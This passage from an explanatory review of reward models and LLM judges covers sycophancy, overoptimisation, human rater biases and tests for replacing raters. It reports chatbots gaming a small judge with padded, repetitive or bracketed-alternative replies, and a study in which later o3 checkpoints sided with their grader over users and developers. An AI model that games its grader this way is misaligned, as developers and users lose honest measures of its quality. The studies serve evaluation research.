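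Replacing human raters with a model and a set of written principles doesn't necessarily prevent a reward model from favouring sycophancy. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), Google's Gemma chose between replies using Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which discourages sycophancy. The researchers fitted a reward model to these choices, with a separate weight for each behaviour on a list, and the weight for sycophancy was positive. They could correct this by restricting the weights for undesirable behaviours to zero or below, and penalising sycophancy made the scores less sensitive to users' stated opinions. An ordinary reward model has no such weight to adjust, and Fein and colleagues couldn't remove its sycophancy by deleting a single direction.

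In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the chatbot had become too flattering. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. Its tests before release had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it.

### When correcting one bias strengthens another

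The biases are connected, so removing one can make another worse. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model with a Skywork reward model and subtracted a penalty for length:

new reward = original reward − λ × (tokens / 100)

With λ at 4 or 8, the replies became shorter, as intended, but the chatbot also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. With λ at 0, confidence and accuracy were the same as before training, so the penalty caused both changes.

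Fein and colleagues tested five models, including the same Skywork model, and all five preferred a direct wrong answer to a wrong answer that began by admitting uncertainty. Sounding certain was apparently another way to get a high score once length was penalised.

A test on a fixed set of replies can't detect this kind of shift, because the replies that cause trouble appear only after training. Lamparth and colleagues prove that a successful correction, a shift to another bias and an overcorrection can produce identical results on a fixed test set, even if the tester knows the true quality of every reply. They reviewed 30 published corrections and found none with enough reported evidence to show that it had removed a bias rather than shifted it or overcorrected. They recommend optimising a chatbot against the corrected score, then measuring its accuracy and any changes in length, confidence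 and sycophancy.

### How overoptimisation works

Even without an obvious bias like length, a score stops being a good guide if a developer optimises for it hard enough. Measuring this with people would take an enormous number of votes, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model instead. They treated the scores from this "gold" model, which had 6 billion parameters, as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, and they used 90,000 of these to train smaller "proxy" models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

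They then optimised a chatbot's replies against a proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning. Best-of-n sampling generates n replies and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, while reinforcement learning trains the chatbot itself to raise that score. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

The team measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the distribution of replies hasn't changed and grows as it moves away from the original. For best-of-n, it is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.4 for 10 replies and 5.9 for 1,000. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gold score R:

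Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the improvement over the original chatbot, so it starts at zero. The constant α describes the initial benefit of optimising, and β describes how quickly further optimisation erodes it. Both constants depend on the proxy and differ between the two methods.

If α is 1 and β is 0.25 for best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2, which corresponds to choosing from about 150 replies. The improvement at that point is 1. Choosing from about 22,000 replies gives d = 3 and an improvement of only 0.75, and at d = 4 the improvement is zero.

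Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data for up to 1,000 replies, and it still fit when they went up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were hardly better than chance. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original chatbot. In these experiments, the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, though the team warns that this may depend on the training settings.

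Random error explains only part of the pattern. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and that the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance. A reply that scores 4 points above average on the proxy can then be expected to score only 2 points above average on the gold score, because noise accounts for the other 2. The proxy exaggerates the improvement, but the gold score still rises with it. For the gold score to fall, the proxy must have systematic errors at the extremes. For example, a little more detail might improve most answers, but a model that had learned to reward detail would keep rewarding it even after it had made the answer unreadable.

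Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a chatbot on pairs of preferred and rejected replies without a separate reward model, but it is still prone to overoptimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits this kind of training when GPT-4's judgments replace the gold score. Correcting for length didn't prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

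Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, to find out how far a given amount of data allows a developer to optimise. If M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the permitted KL divergence, the achievable improvement grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

Once K is larger than log M, more optimisation doesn't help and may do harm. More data raises the limit, but slowly. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the achievable improvement by only about 41%.

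All these studies use a model in place of people. They show how one model's score diverges from another's, but people could start to prefer the earlier chatbot at quite a different point.

### Which evaluators are good to train on?

Frick and colleagues tested this with real votes. They used DPO to train nine copies of Llama 3.1 8B, each with a different reward model. The original model wrote 16 replies to each of 8,000 prompts. For each reward model, the team paired the highest-scoring reply to a prompt with a lower-ranked one. They then put the nine trained models on Chatbot Arena for six days with three unmodified Llama models, and collected 12,190 votes.

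Training with the best reward model, Athene-RM-70B, raised the chatbot's Arena score from 1178 to 1216, enough to win about 55% of votes against the original. Four of the nine reward models produced no improvement, including Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, which had ranked existing chatbots almost exactly as people did but predicted individual votes poorly.

The best predictor of the new chatbots' scores was how often a reward model picked the response that human voters preferred in each pair. The correlation reached 0.80 when the team judged each reward model by its accuracy on the types of message it handled worst, perhaps because a chatbot can exploit any weak spot during training. How well a reward model ranked existing chatbots had almost no correlation with those scores.

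This makes sense because all 16 replies to a prompt came from the same chatbot. An evaluator may be able to rank finished chatbots by recognising the style of the better ones, but that is little help in choosing among replies that share a style. An evaluator that is good enough to compare finished chatbots may therefore be unsafe to train on.

The correlations are very uncertain because the experiment had only nine reward models. A measured correlation of 0.80 is compatible with a true value from about 0.3 to 0.95, and a true correlation of 0.6 could easily have produced a much weaker measured one. The experiment also used one base chatbot and one round of DPO, in which the chatbot can't find new replies that exploit the reward model, as it can repeatedly during reinforcement learning.

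### Chatbots that exploit a judge

*Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* gives an extreme example. The researchers trained a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters to continue everyday conversations as a person would. Another copy of the same model judged each continuation against what the real person had said, giving up to one point for similar meaning and one for including all the relevant information.

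The team dropped intentionality and style because even Claude Opus 4.5's scores had agreed poorly with human ratings on them. On the two criteria they kept, Claude's correlation with human ratings was above 0.5, and the small judge's scores agreed fairly well with Claude's.

During training, the judge's average score rose to about 1.4 out of 2, or 1.8 when the model could reason before replying. Two people then compared 100 of each model's continuations with the real ones, without knowing which was which. The original model won 36.5% of its comparisons. The models trained on the judge's scores, with and without reasoning, won none. Training directly on the real replies raised the win rate to 47.25%.

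The trained models had found several ways to get a high score without sounding like a person:

- writing very long replies, full of reassurance and politeness
- restating details from the conversation or repeating recent turns word for word
- asking unnecessary questions
- putting several alternative replies in brackets, so that one of them might match

The team blocked some of these tricks with filters and a length-based reward, but others appeared. A small judge was probably easier to fool than a large one would have been, and imitating a particular speaker is a different task from being a good chatbot. Still, a correlation above 0.5 before training did not prevent complete failure afterwards.

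Training may also teach a more general tendency to please the grader. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run and taught each one that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another. Later versions sided more with the grader.

### Evaluating with a different model

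A chatbot's score from the preference model used to train it is poor evidence that the chatbot has improved. As Lambert points out, the training reward can keep climbing after scores on other evaluations have begun to fall. Developers should therefore evaluate with a different model, preferably one trained on different data.

Bai and colleagues split their human comparisons in half and trained a separate preference model on each half. They then trained chatbots on one model's scores and checked them with the other model. The two models agreed fairly well for about the first 150,000 training samples, after which the one used for training gave higher scores. Larger preference models were more robust.

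This check can find errors specific to one model, but not errors that both models share. Both halves of the data came from the same crowdworkers, so a chatbot that exploited their liking for web links by inventing more links could have improved its score on both models. A judge from another company is more independent, but it may have the same bias towards length or confidence. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, the tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, which had played no part in training, but they didn't necessarily fail.

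The second model also loses its independence if developers use it to make decisions. If they train 50 versions of a chatbot and keep the one that the second model scores highest, they are selecting partly for that model's errors, as in best-of-50 sampling, even though they didn't train any of the versions on its scores.

Regular human comparisons avoid this dependence on a single fixed model. Bai and colleagues collected new comparisons of their latest chatbots' responses about once a week and used them to retrain both the preference models and the chatbots. Crowdworkers then rated the retrained chatbots significantly higher. A developer who can't afford to do this weekly could still ask people to compare the current chatbot with an earlier version a few times during training. With 400 comparisons, the standard error is about 2.5 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a serious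 decline but not a slight one.

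## Is human preference itself a sound standard?

Asking people again can expose a preference model's errors, but not people's own errors, such as preferring responses with broken web links. A model that predicts these mistaken preferences still counts as accurate. The usefulness of that accuracy depends on why people choose as they do and which people the developers ask.

### Errors that people overlook

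Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, looked for the reasons behind votes on Chatbot Arena. They took about 5,200 pairs of replies and had GPT-4 Turbo rate each reply on 29 properties, such as friendliness, length and freedom from severe errors. They then fitted a logistic regression to the votes:

P(A chosen) = σ(Σ αᵢφᵢ)

Here φᵢ is +1 if reply A does better than B on property i, −1 if it does worse and 0 if they are level, and αᵢ is the weight that voters give the property. If A is better on that property alone, the probability that people choose it is σ(αᵢ). The team also had 32 language models choose between the same replies, and fitted the weights for each of them. These are the probabilities for errors:

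| The reply has | People | GPT-4 Turbo | Highest of the other 31 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer severe errors | 62.9% | 76.2% | 65.3% |
| Fewer moderate errors | 52.5% | 58.0% | 55.7% |
| Fewer minor errors | 49.0% | 50.1% | 50.5% |

People penalised severe errors, but smaller ones made almost no difference to their votes. They gave little credit for correcting a user's mistake and favoured replies that supported an opinion in the user's message, which preference models learn as sycophancy. They also disliked replies that admitted limits, which is reasonable if the other reply answers the question, but not if it makes something up.

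The comparison with GPT-4 Turbo is weaker evidence against human voters than it looks, because GPT-4 Turbo also decided which replies contained errors, so its 76.2% partly measures agreement with itself. None of the other 31 models scored more than 2.4 points above people on severe errors. Still, four of the researchers agreed with 85% of the errors GPT-4 Turbo had marked, so most of the errors voters overlooked were probably real.

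In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), one group of crowdworkers rated the overall quality of 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and another marked ten kinds of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality rating most, and factual errors lowered it much less. One likely reason is that checking a fact takes effort, while anyone can see at once whether a reply sounds confident.

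The team then used hidden instructions to make language models write either authoritatively or hesitantly, and checked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves. Crowdworkers noticed fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was widest for the authoritative texts. Crowdworkers marked more factual errors in the hesitant texts than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer, which suggests that the crowdworkers mistook hesitation for error.

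Assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68. Better answers may also sound surer, so this doesn't show that people reward confidence for its own sake. The researchers also designed the experiment, so they weren't neutral checkers. But the result for hesitant texts is hard to explain unless tone had some effect.

Better raters could reduce the problem. Hosking and colleagues suggest training annotators and paying them to be careful, or combining several people's judgments of each text. It is less clear that replacing overall choices with a checklist would help. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), annotators judged outputs that the researchers had deliberately made better or worse. Direct comparisons detected these differences more reliably than scoring against expert-written rubrics, and took a median of 1.9 minutes instead of 4.7. People still chose the better output only 66.9% of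 the time.

People may also be harder to manipulate than some automatic judges. Li and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to write answers with the three properties that each judge liked most. Its win rate rose from 50% to 82% when GPT-3.5 Turbo was the judge but stayed at 50% with human judges, where the largest gain for any of the four chatbots tested was three questions out of 80. Losing human votes was easier, and one chatbot's win rate fell by 20 percentage points when its answers had the properties people liked least. The human judges were two of the researchers, who may have read more carefully than ordinary voters.

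### What an average preference hides

Suppose 60% of a chatbot's users like short replies and 40% like detailed ones. Given a short reply A and a detailed reply B, 90% of the first group choose A, but only 20% of the second group do. Overall, the share choosing A is

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62.

In a second hypothetical population, everyone has the same mild leaning and chooses A 62% of the time. A preference model trained only on the votes can't distinguish the two populations, so in both cases it learns to score A about 0.49 points above B.

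The two populations need different chatbots, though. In the second population, no chatbot can do better than always giving the short reply. In the first, doing so gives 80% of the minority the reply they like less, while a chatbot that knew each user's group could give the preferred reply 86% of the time. The result also depends on which raters the developer recruits. If 40% came from the first group and 60% from the second, 48% of raters would choose A, and the model would learn to prefer B.

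To find such divisions, researchers need to know who the raters are. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) records 8,011 conversations between 1,500 people born in 75 countries and 21 language models, and links every rating to the rater's profile. The researchers encouraged many participants to discuss their values or something controversial. Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than overall, and Llama 7B ranked seven places lower among those in Asia.

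Some of these shifts are probably chance, because rankings from random samples of 100 people also varied a lot. A simulation in the same study shows the effect of sampling more clearly. In it, 100 participants chose a model for everyone, and the study measured how well other people had rated that model. When all 100 were white, the average result for the whole population was slightly better than with a representative group, but non-white participants were worse off. Someone who compared only the averages would therefore have preferred the all-white group.

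In the US sample, the most popular model received the top rating only 45% of the time. Participants disagreed less than this figure suggests, because they usually saw four replies and chance alone would give 25%. A person might also rate one model's reply highest and still prefer another model over a longer period.

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) compared 28 models using 23,404 participants in the US and UK, and found that rankings varied more with age than with politics or ethnicity. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came second among Britons aged 18 to 34 and tenth among those over 55. Many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, so a shift of a few places may reflect a tiny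 difference in votes. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a 95.6% probability of being first overall.

Different groups of people can share a preference that only weakly matches logical quality. In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026), people judged how persuasive language models were, and each age group up to 60 ranked the models almost the same way as all the judges combined (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.96 to 0.98). Part of that agreement is automatic, since each group's votes count towards the overall ranking. But the same groups agreed much less with a ranking by logical quality, with alphas of 0.37 to 0.51. A more representative sample wouldn't have corrected this, because all the groups shared the preference.

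A single vote is weak evidence of what someone wants, because even one person's preference may be unsettled. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that annotators failed to notice when researchers swapped their preferences. In PRISM, what participants said they valued in a survey correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for choosing a reply. Averages can still be steady when individuals are inconsistent, as Ji and colleagues showed by collecting ratings of the same ten chatbots twice.

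### Can preference models adapt to different tastes?

A preference model should be able to take into account what users say they want. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested this with 1,097 cases. In each case, language models wrote four replies in clearly different styles, then a prompt to suit each reply. For example, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, and another asks for an explanation to give teenagers at a community safety workshop. For each prompt, the preference model has to score the matching reply highest.

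The best of 24 reward models was right only 49.27% of the time on a task where guessing would give 25%. The best accuracy at choosing between two replies was 70%. The reward models had apparently learned what a good reply generally looks like, and often didn't change their scores enough when the prompt required something different.

Language models wrote both the prompts and the replies, so these preferences don't come from real groups of users. The researchers inspected a random 20% of the cases by hand. *RMGAP* therefore tests whether a reward model responds to a stated wish, which should be easier than guessing the taste of someone who hasn't stated one. It is also a criticism of the reward models rather than of preference as a standard, because a person who had asked for the legal definition would presumably choose it.

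One remedy is to report results for each group separately. Another is to give the preference model information about the user, but this could bring back the first problem, since a model that knows a user's opinions can also learn to reward agreement with them.

### Harm to people who don't vote

Someone who asks a chatbot how to break into a car may be pleased with clear instructions, but the car's owner doesn't get to rate the reply. On Chatbot Arena, the people who made the requests also voted on the replies. Li and colleagues report that harmlessness was among the three properties these voters liked least in replies to unsafe requests.

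Ordinary conversations don't provide much information about safety either. Petrova and colleagues asked participants which of two models did better on trust, ethics and safety, and 65% of the comparisons ended in a tie, compared with 10% for the overall winner.

The usual answer is to let people choose freely but judge harm separately, as Sparrow does with its rules. This works only if the separate judge can recognise harm. The DSTC12 competition had a safety task in which entrants labelled chatbot replies as safe or unsafe. Mendonça and colleagues report the results as ROC-AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen unsafe reply a higher risk score than a randomly chosen safe one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance.

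| Detector | Multilingual set | Cultural set |
|---|---|---|
| Winning team | 0.96 | 0.48 |
| Second team | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| Baseline (Llama Guard 3 1B) | 0.81 | 0.51 |

The organisers made the multilingual set by translating English conversations, so it mostly contains the same harms in different languages. The 437 replies in the cultural set came from SafeWorld, a dataset built on the customs and laws of 50 countries. A reply might recommend a gift that is polite in one country and insulting in another. No detector did meaningfully better than guessing on these replies. The winning team's official average was still 0.90, because the cultural set counted for no more than any one language.

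The labels may be partly to blame. The official definition of "unsafe" covered seven hazards, including violent crime, hate and self-harm, but the cultural labels depended on whether a reply broke a particular custom or law. A detector could therefore apply the definition correctly and still disagree with the labels. GPT-4o assigned these labels, and a single graduate student checked them. Only two teams took part, again with small models, so a larger model might do better.

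A separate harm detector is still better than counting the vote of the person who wants the dangerous answer, but it also relies on human judgment. The people who write the list of hazards and label the examples decide what counts as harmful, and they may know little about the places where the chatbot is used.

### Good replies and good conversations

A person comparing two replies can't see how the conversation would continue after each one. They may prefer reassurance because it is more pleasant, even if a slightly tedious question might lead to a solution to the user's problem three turns later.

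Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Enjoy Your Talk*, compared scores for single turns with the outcome of the whole conversation. A language model played users with a personality and a goal, who talked to each of 17 models for up to ten turns. A language model also rated every reply for empathy, fit with the user's personality and human-like interaction, and decided at the end whether the chatbot had helped the user reach the goal. The table shows two of the chatbots on the harder of two sets of users:

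| Measure | Claude Opus 4.7 | Seed 2.0 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy (0 to 100) | 65 | 58 |
| Fit with the user's personality | 94 | 83 |
| Human-like interaction | 93 | 63 |
| Users who reached their goal | 69% | 88% |

The chatbot whose individual replies scored higher helped fewer users reach their goals. Across all 17 models, most scores for individual replies were close together, while the share of goals reached ranged from 53% to 90%.

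The experiment involved no human participants, and Gemini 3.1 Pro both played the users and judged the results. It therefore shows that scores for single replies can fail to reflect the outcome of a conversation, but it does not show that human votes would have the same problem.

The study also had the chatbots identify what the user really wanted at each turn, and their accuracy differed by a factor of nine or more. Seed 2.0 Lite was right only 8% of the time, yet it helped 89% of users reach their goal. This finding is weaker than it appears. Guessing among the eight possible answers would be right 12.5% of the time, so some models may have had trouble with the format of the question.

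Developers can respond by rewarding each reply according to how the conversation turns out. *CollabLLM* (2025) does this by simulating how the conversation might continue after each possible reply. The method requires a score for the whole conversation, which could come from people comparing complete chats. A developer can therefore accept the objection to judging the next reply alone without giving up on human preference.

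### Preferred replies and human-like replies

People can prefer a chatbot's answers even when they find them less human-like, so training on human preferences may not make a chatbot talk like a person. In *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), 100 annotators compared AI answers with real answers from an online platform. They judged the AI answers less human-like in 93.3% of comparisons but preferred them in 60.4%. They made both judgments on the same screen, so one may have influenced the other.

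Human-likeness and preference also diverge in speech. In *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls* (Girard, D'Avirro and colleagues, 2026), listeners compared synthetic voices with actors' voices. They chose the synthetic voice as more human 19% of the time, but as the one they would rather talk to 36% of the time. None of three automatic naturalness scores predicted which voice they would rather talk to. The difference isn't always in the same direction, however. *HumT DumT* (2025) found that people preferred less human-like text overall but slightly more human-like greetings.

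Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, explain why training on preferences can widen this gap even if people wrote all the replies. Suppose a model already answers exactly as people do. Preference training then aims for a new distribution:

new share of a reply ∝ human share × e^(reward/β)

The constant β controls how closely the model must stay to its starting point. Suppose 70% of people answer a question briefly and 30% thoroughly, and the thorough answer has a reward 1 point higher. With β = 1, the model should answer thoroughly 54% of the time. If people liked the brief answer better by the same margin, it should answer briefly 86% of the time. The model keeps the human distribution only if every human answer has the same reward.

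The team tested this with two language models and two collections of answers, from Reddit and Stack Exchange, that people had written and voted on. In all four combinations, giving popular answers more weight in training made the model worse at predicting unseen human answers than weighting all answers equally. Assigning the same weights at random worsened these predictions at least as much, without making the model any better at predicting votes. The loss therefore came from weighting the answers unequally, and can occur even when people don't dislike human-like writing.

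The starting model also matters. When Yuan and colleagues trained a model to imitate human answers and then applied DPO, its answers moved away from people's in all four combinations. When they started from an ordinary assistant, the same training moved its answers closer to people's in three of the four, probably because the training also included examples of how people write.

This is a serious problem for anyone who uses a chatbot to simulate survey respondents or users. It matters much less for a chatbot that helps people, since few users want an assistant to write as briefly or carelessly as a typical forum poster. Yuan and colleagues also warn that more human-like models could be better at impersonation and manipulation.

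### Whose choice does a metric contain?

Measuring a single quality, such as coherence, instead of preference still relies on human judgement, because somebody has to decide what counts as coherent and whether more of it is better. High entailment, for example, has opposite meanings in the Utterance Entailment score and FineD-Eval, and users didn't vote on which was right.

People's choices also shape the training data and the prompt. An NLI model learns its labels from particular annotators or from rules that researchers wrote. A developer who asks a language model to rate empathy chooses the definition. These choices are easy to forget because the resulting score is a number with a neutral-sounding name. With a dataset like PRISM, a critic can look up who gave each rating, recalculate the ranking for another group and show that the result changes.

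Most preference data aren't that open. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, point out that developers had rarely released their reward models or tested them rigorously, which hid how values entered the chatbots trained on them. They also question the assumption that any preference can be measured and combined with other people's into one number. If a company doesn't say who its raters were or what it asked them, its preference model is no more open than a coherence score about whose judgment it contains. A published coherence prompt would at least let outsiders see how coherence was defined.

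## When can a learned judge replace human raters?

A developer can use a learned judge, either a preference model or an LLM judge, in two ways. In full replacement, people rate a validation set once, and if the judge does well enough on it, the judge alone rates everything afterwards. In partial use, people rate a small random sample in every evaluation, and the developer uses their ratings to correct the judge's average.

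A learned judge can fully replace human raters only if its errors stay the same as they were on the validation set. If humans still rate some of the responses, each evaluation measures those errors again, so a bad judge costs money but doesn't bias the result.

### The Alternative Annotator Test

A correlation or an accuracy doesn't settle whether a judge is good enough to replace people, because there is no agreed pass mark and the best achievable score depends on how much the raters disagree. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, compare the judge with each human rater in turn. The test needs at least three people and between 50 and 100 items:

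1. Leave out one person.
2. For each item, calculate how well the judge's answer matches those of the remaining people, and do the same for the person left out. With categories, this is the share of the others who gave the same answer. With numerical ratings, it is the typical distance from theirs.
3. Find the share of items on which the judge matched the others at least as well as the person did, and the share on which the person matched them at least as well as the judge did. A tie counts for both.
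4. Test whether the judge's share is significantly higher than the person's share minus an allowance, ε. The allowance reflects the lower cost of the judge. Calderon and colleagues use 0.1 when the people are crowdworkers, 0.15 for trained raters and 0.2 for experts.
5. Repeat this for every person, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

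Suppose three experts compare 100 pairs of conversations. The judge matches the second and third experts better than the first expert does on 17 pairs, worse on 23, and equally well on 60. Counting ties for both, the judge's share is 77% and the first expert's is 83%. With an allowance (ε) of 20 points, the expert's 6-point lead is significantly below the allowance (t = −2.2), so the judge wins even though the expert did slightly better. With an allowance of 10 points, the same data would give t = −0.6 and the judge would lose. A pass therefore means that the judge is good enough for the allowance the developer chose, and the result should always be reported with ε.

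Calderon and colleagues tried six models from 2024 on ten datasets. The table shows how many passed when the prompt contained no examples. Two couldn't process images, so only four took the tests that included images.

| Task | Raters | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Star ratings implied by restaurant reviews | Crowdworkers | 6 of 6 |
| Sentiment about aspects of a restaurant | Crowdworkers | 5 of 6 |
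| Yes-or-no questions about climate articles | Trained | 5 of 6 |
| Quality of prompts | Trained | 2 of 6 |
| Relationship between two words | Crowdworkers | 2 of 6 |
| Emotional support for queer young people | Experts | 2 of 6 |
| Features of skin lesions in images | Trained | 2 of 4 |
| Descriptions of abstract shapes | Crowdworkers | 1 of 4 |
| Quality of news summaries | Experts | 0 of 6 |
| Comparison of two chatbot conversations (MT-Bench) | Experts | 0 of 6 |

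Adding four examples to the prompt let two models pass the test on the summaries. No prompting method let any model pass on MT-Bench, the only one of the ten tasks that resembles choosing between chatbots.

But that failure is weak evidence against the judges. Each MT-Bench item had only about two ratings, so leaving out one expert usually left only one rating for comparison. GPT-4o matched that rating as well as or better than the omitted expert 77% of the time. Calderon and colleagues point out that disagreement among the raters makes the comparison noisier and a pass less likely, even for a good judge. The MT-Bench data neither justify replacing the experts nor show that GPT-4o was worse.

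The results also differed between qualities in the same dataset. On the summaries, most models passed for coherence and relevance but failed for fluency and consistency with the article. On emotional support, every model passed for sensitivity, but none passed for four of the other nine qualities. A developer who has validated a judge for one quality therefore needs to test it again for each of the others.

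### When different people rated different items

The leave-one-out step requires a fixed group of people who have all rated the same items. Preference data rarely meet this requirement, because thousands of users may contribute a few judgments each. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) replaces single ratings instead of whole raters, so the test can be run without knowing who gave which rating.

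The test draws a random sample of items and three human ratings for each, then calculates Krippendorff's alpha, the chance-corrected measure of agreement, for these panels of three. Next it swaps one rating in each panel for the judge's and calculates alpha again. It repeats this with several hundred random samples. The judge passes if, in at least 95% of them, agreement falls by less than

allowance = 0.1 × (1 − human agreement).

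The allowance is 0.06 when people agree at 0.40 and 0.02 when they agree at 0.80, so a judge has to be more accurate on a task where people nearly always agree.

In simulations where the right answers were known, judges that were more accurate than the people passed 88% of the time with 100 items and 98% with 200. Less accurate judges passed less than 5% of the time. In a similar check on one real dataset of images with known labels, eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

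Omar and colleagues then tested 18 models on 20 datasets. With a prompt that told the model to reason first, 71 of 201 judge-dataset combinations (35%) passed. When they used the best of up to five prompting methods for each combination, 95 (47%) passed. The second figure is probably a little too high, because trying several prompts on the same items gives a judge several chances to pass by luck. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompt.

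Whether a judge passed depended more on the task than on the model. Every judge passed the test for restaurant reviews, and none passed it for ratings of persuasion or loneliness. Human raters agreed very closely about loneliness (0.90), but swapping in even the best judge lowered agreement to 0.61. High agreement among humans doesn't mean a judge will do well on the task.

About 100 items are often enough to show that a judge can replace human raters. Among judges that passed with 300 items, the average number needed was 115, and for all but one model it was between 70 and 150. This estimate excludes judges that failed, so it doesn't show how many items are needed to establish that a judge is unsuitable. Each item needs at least three human ratings, so 100 items require at least 300. The Chatbot Arena votes in the PPE benchmark have only one voter per comparison, so neither test can use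 them.

Passing the test means little when human raters hardly agree, because a judge that answers at random may also pass. If a random judge replaces one of three raters, two of the three pairs will agree only by chance, so average agreement falls to about a third of its former value. If human agreement was 0.20, it would fall by 0.13, more than the allowance of 0.08. If it was 0.05, it would fall by 0.03, within the allowance of 0.095, and the random judge could pass. In the simulations, random judges began to pass when human agreement was below 0.1, and Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when it is at least 0.2.

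Human agreement on preferences is close to this limit. It was 0.28 on MultiPref, which contains people's choices between replies from language models. Swapping in Gemini 3.1 Pro raised agreement to 0.33, while swapping in either of two GPT-5.6 models lowered it to 0.24. Agreement on choices between generated images, videos or voices was 0.12 or less, too low for a pass to be informative.

A judge can also pass the test even if it matches most raters but not a particular group. DICES-350 contains safety ratings of chatbot conversations, with each rater's age, education, gender and race. Four judges passed the test on the full set of ratings. Only Gemma 3 12B also passed within each of the 13 demographic groups, and the other three failed among Latinx raters. Neither test can detect an error that the judge shares with the raters, such as favoring confident answers.

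### When several ratings are legitimate

Both tests treat a rating as the rater's opinion, but some raters would accept more than one answer. A rater asked whether a long reply is helpful might find both "yes" and "no" defensible and pick one because the form requires it. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls such rating tasks indeterminate.

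Suppose seven of ten raters say a reply is helpful and three say it isn't. The raters may firmly disagree, or all ten may think either rating is reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced-choice ratings alone can't distinguish these cases.

How people and judges answer ambiguous questions affects which judge scores best. If people tend to answer "no" when both answers seem reasonable and a judge tends to answer "yes", their answers will often differ even if both find the same questions ambiguous. A cruder judge that tends to answer "no" could score higher.

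Guerdan and colleagues tested five language models as raters of toxicity in online comments. Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched the majority label most often, which is the usual criterion for choosing a judge. They then checked how often each model's decision to allow or block a comment matched the decision implied by all the ratings people would find acceptable. The data didn't include every acceptable rating, so they had to assume how many raters who chose "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic".

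| Share who would also have accepted "toxic" | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 61% | 6% |
| 20% | 68% | 52% |
| 30% | 55% | 84% |
| 40% | 42% | 100% |

The paper's main result is that, at 30%, the usual method selected a judge 34% worse than the best one available. At 20% or less, the usual method made the right choice, and an alternative measure that selected Mistral Small would have done much worse. The experiment shows that the choice of judge can depend on something forced ratings don't record, but not how often the usual method fails, because nobody knows which row of the table matches reality.

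A rating form could let raters tick every answer they consider reasonable, or offer a "maybe" option with instructions to use it when both answers are reasonable. In simulations, one rating per item on a form like this led to as good a choice of judge as three ratings that forced a single choice. A form for comparing two replies could offer "either, depending on what the user wants" as well as a tie.

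### Correcting the judge with a human sample

If a judge fails these tests, or people don't agree enough for a pass to mean anything, it may still be useful beside a human sample. The standard method is prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. Hofer, Maynez and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference*, give its simplest form:

estimate = judge's mean on many items + mean of (human − judge) on a few items

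Suppose a developer wants to know how often people prefer a new chatbot to the old one. The judge prefers the new one in 0.62 of 5,000 comparisons. On a separate random sample of 200 comparisons, people prefer the new one in 0.54 and the judge in 0.61. The corrected estimate is

0.62 + (0.54 − 0.61) = 0.55.

The judge overrates the new chatbot by 0.07 on the items people have checked, so the method subtracts 0.07 from the judge's result on the rest. On average over many samples, the estimate equals the true human preference, however biased the judge is. The judge's 5,000 judgments reduce the random error that comes from having only 200 human ones.

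We can rearrange the same calculation to show how little the judge contributes:

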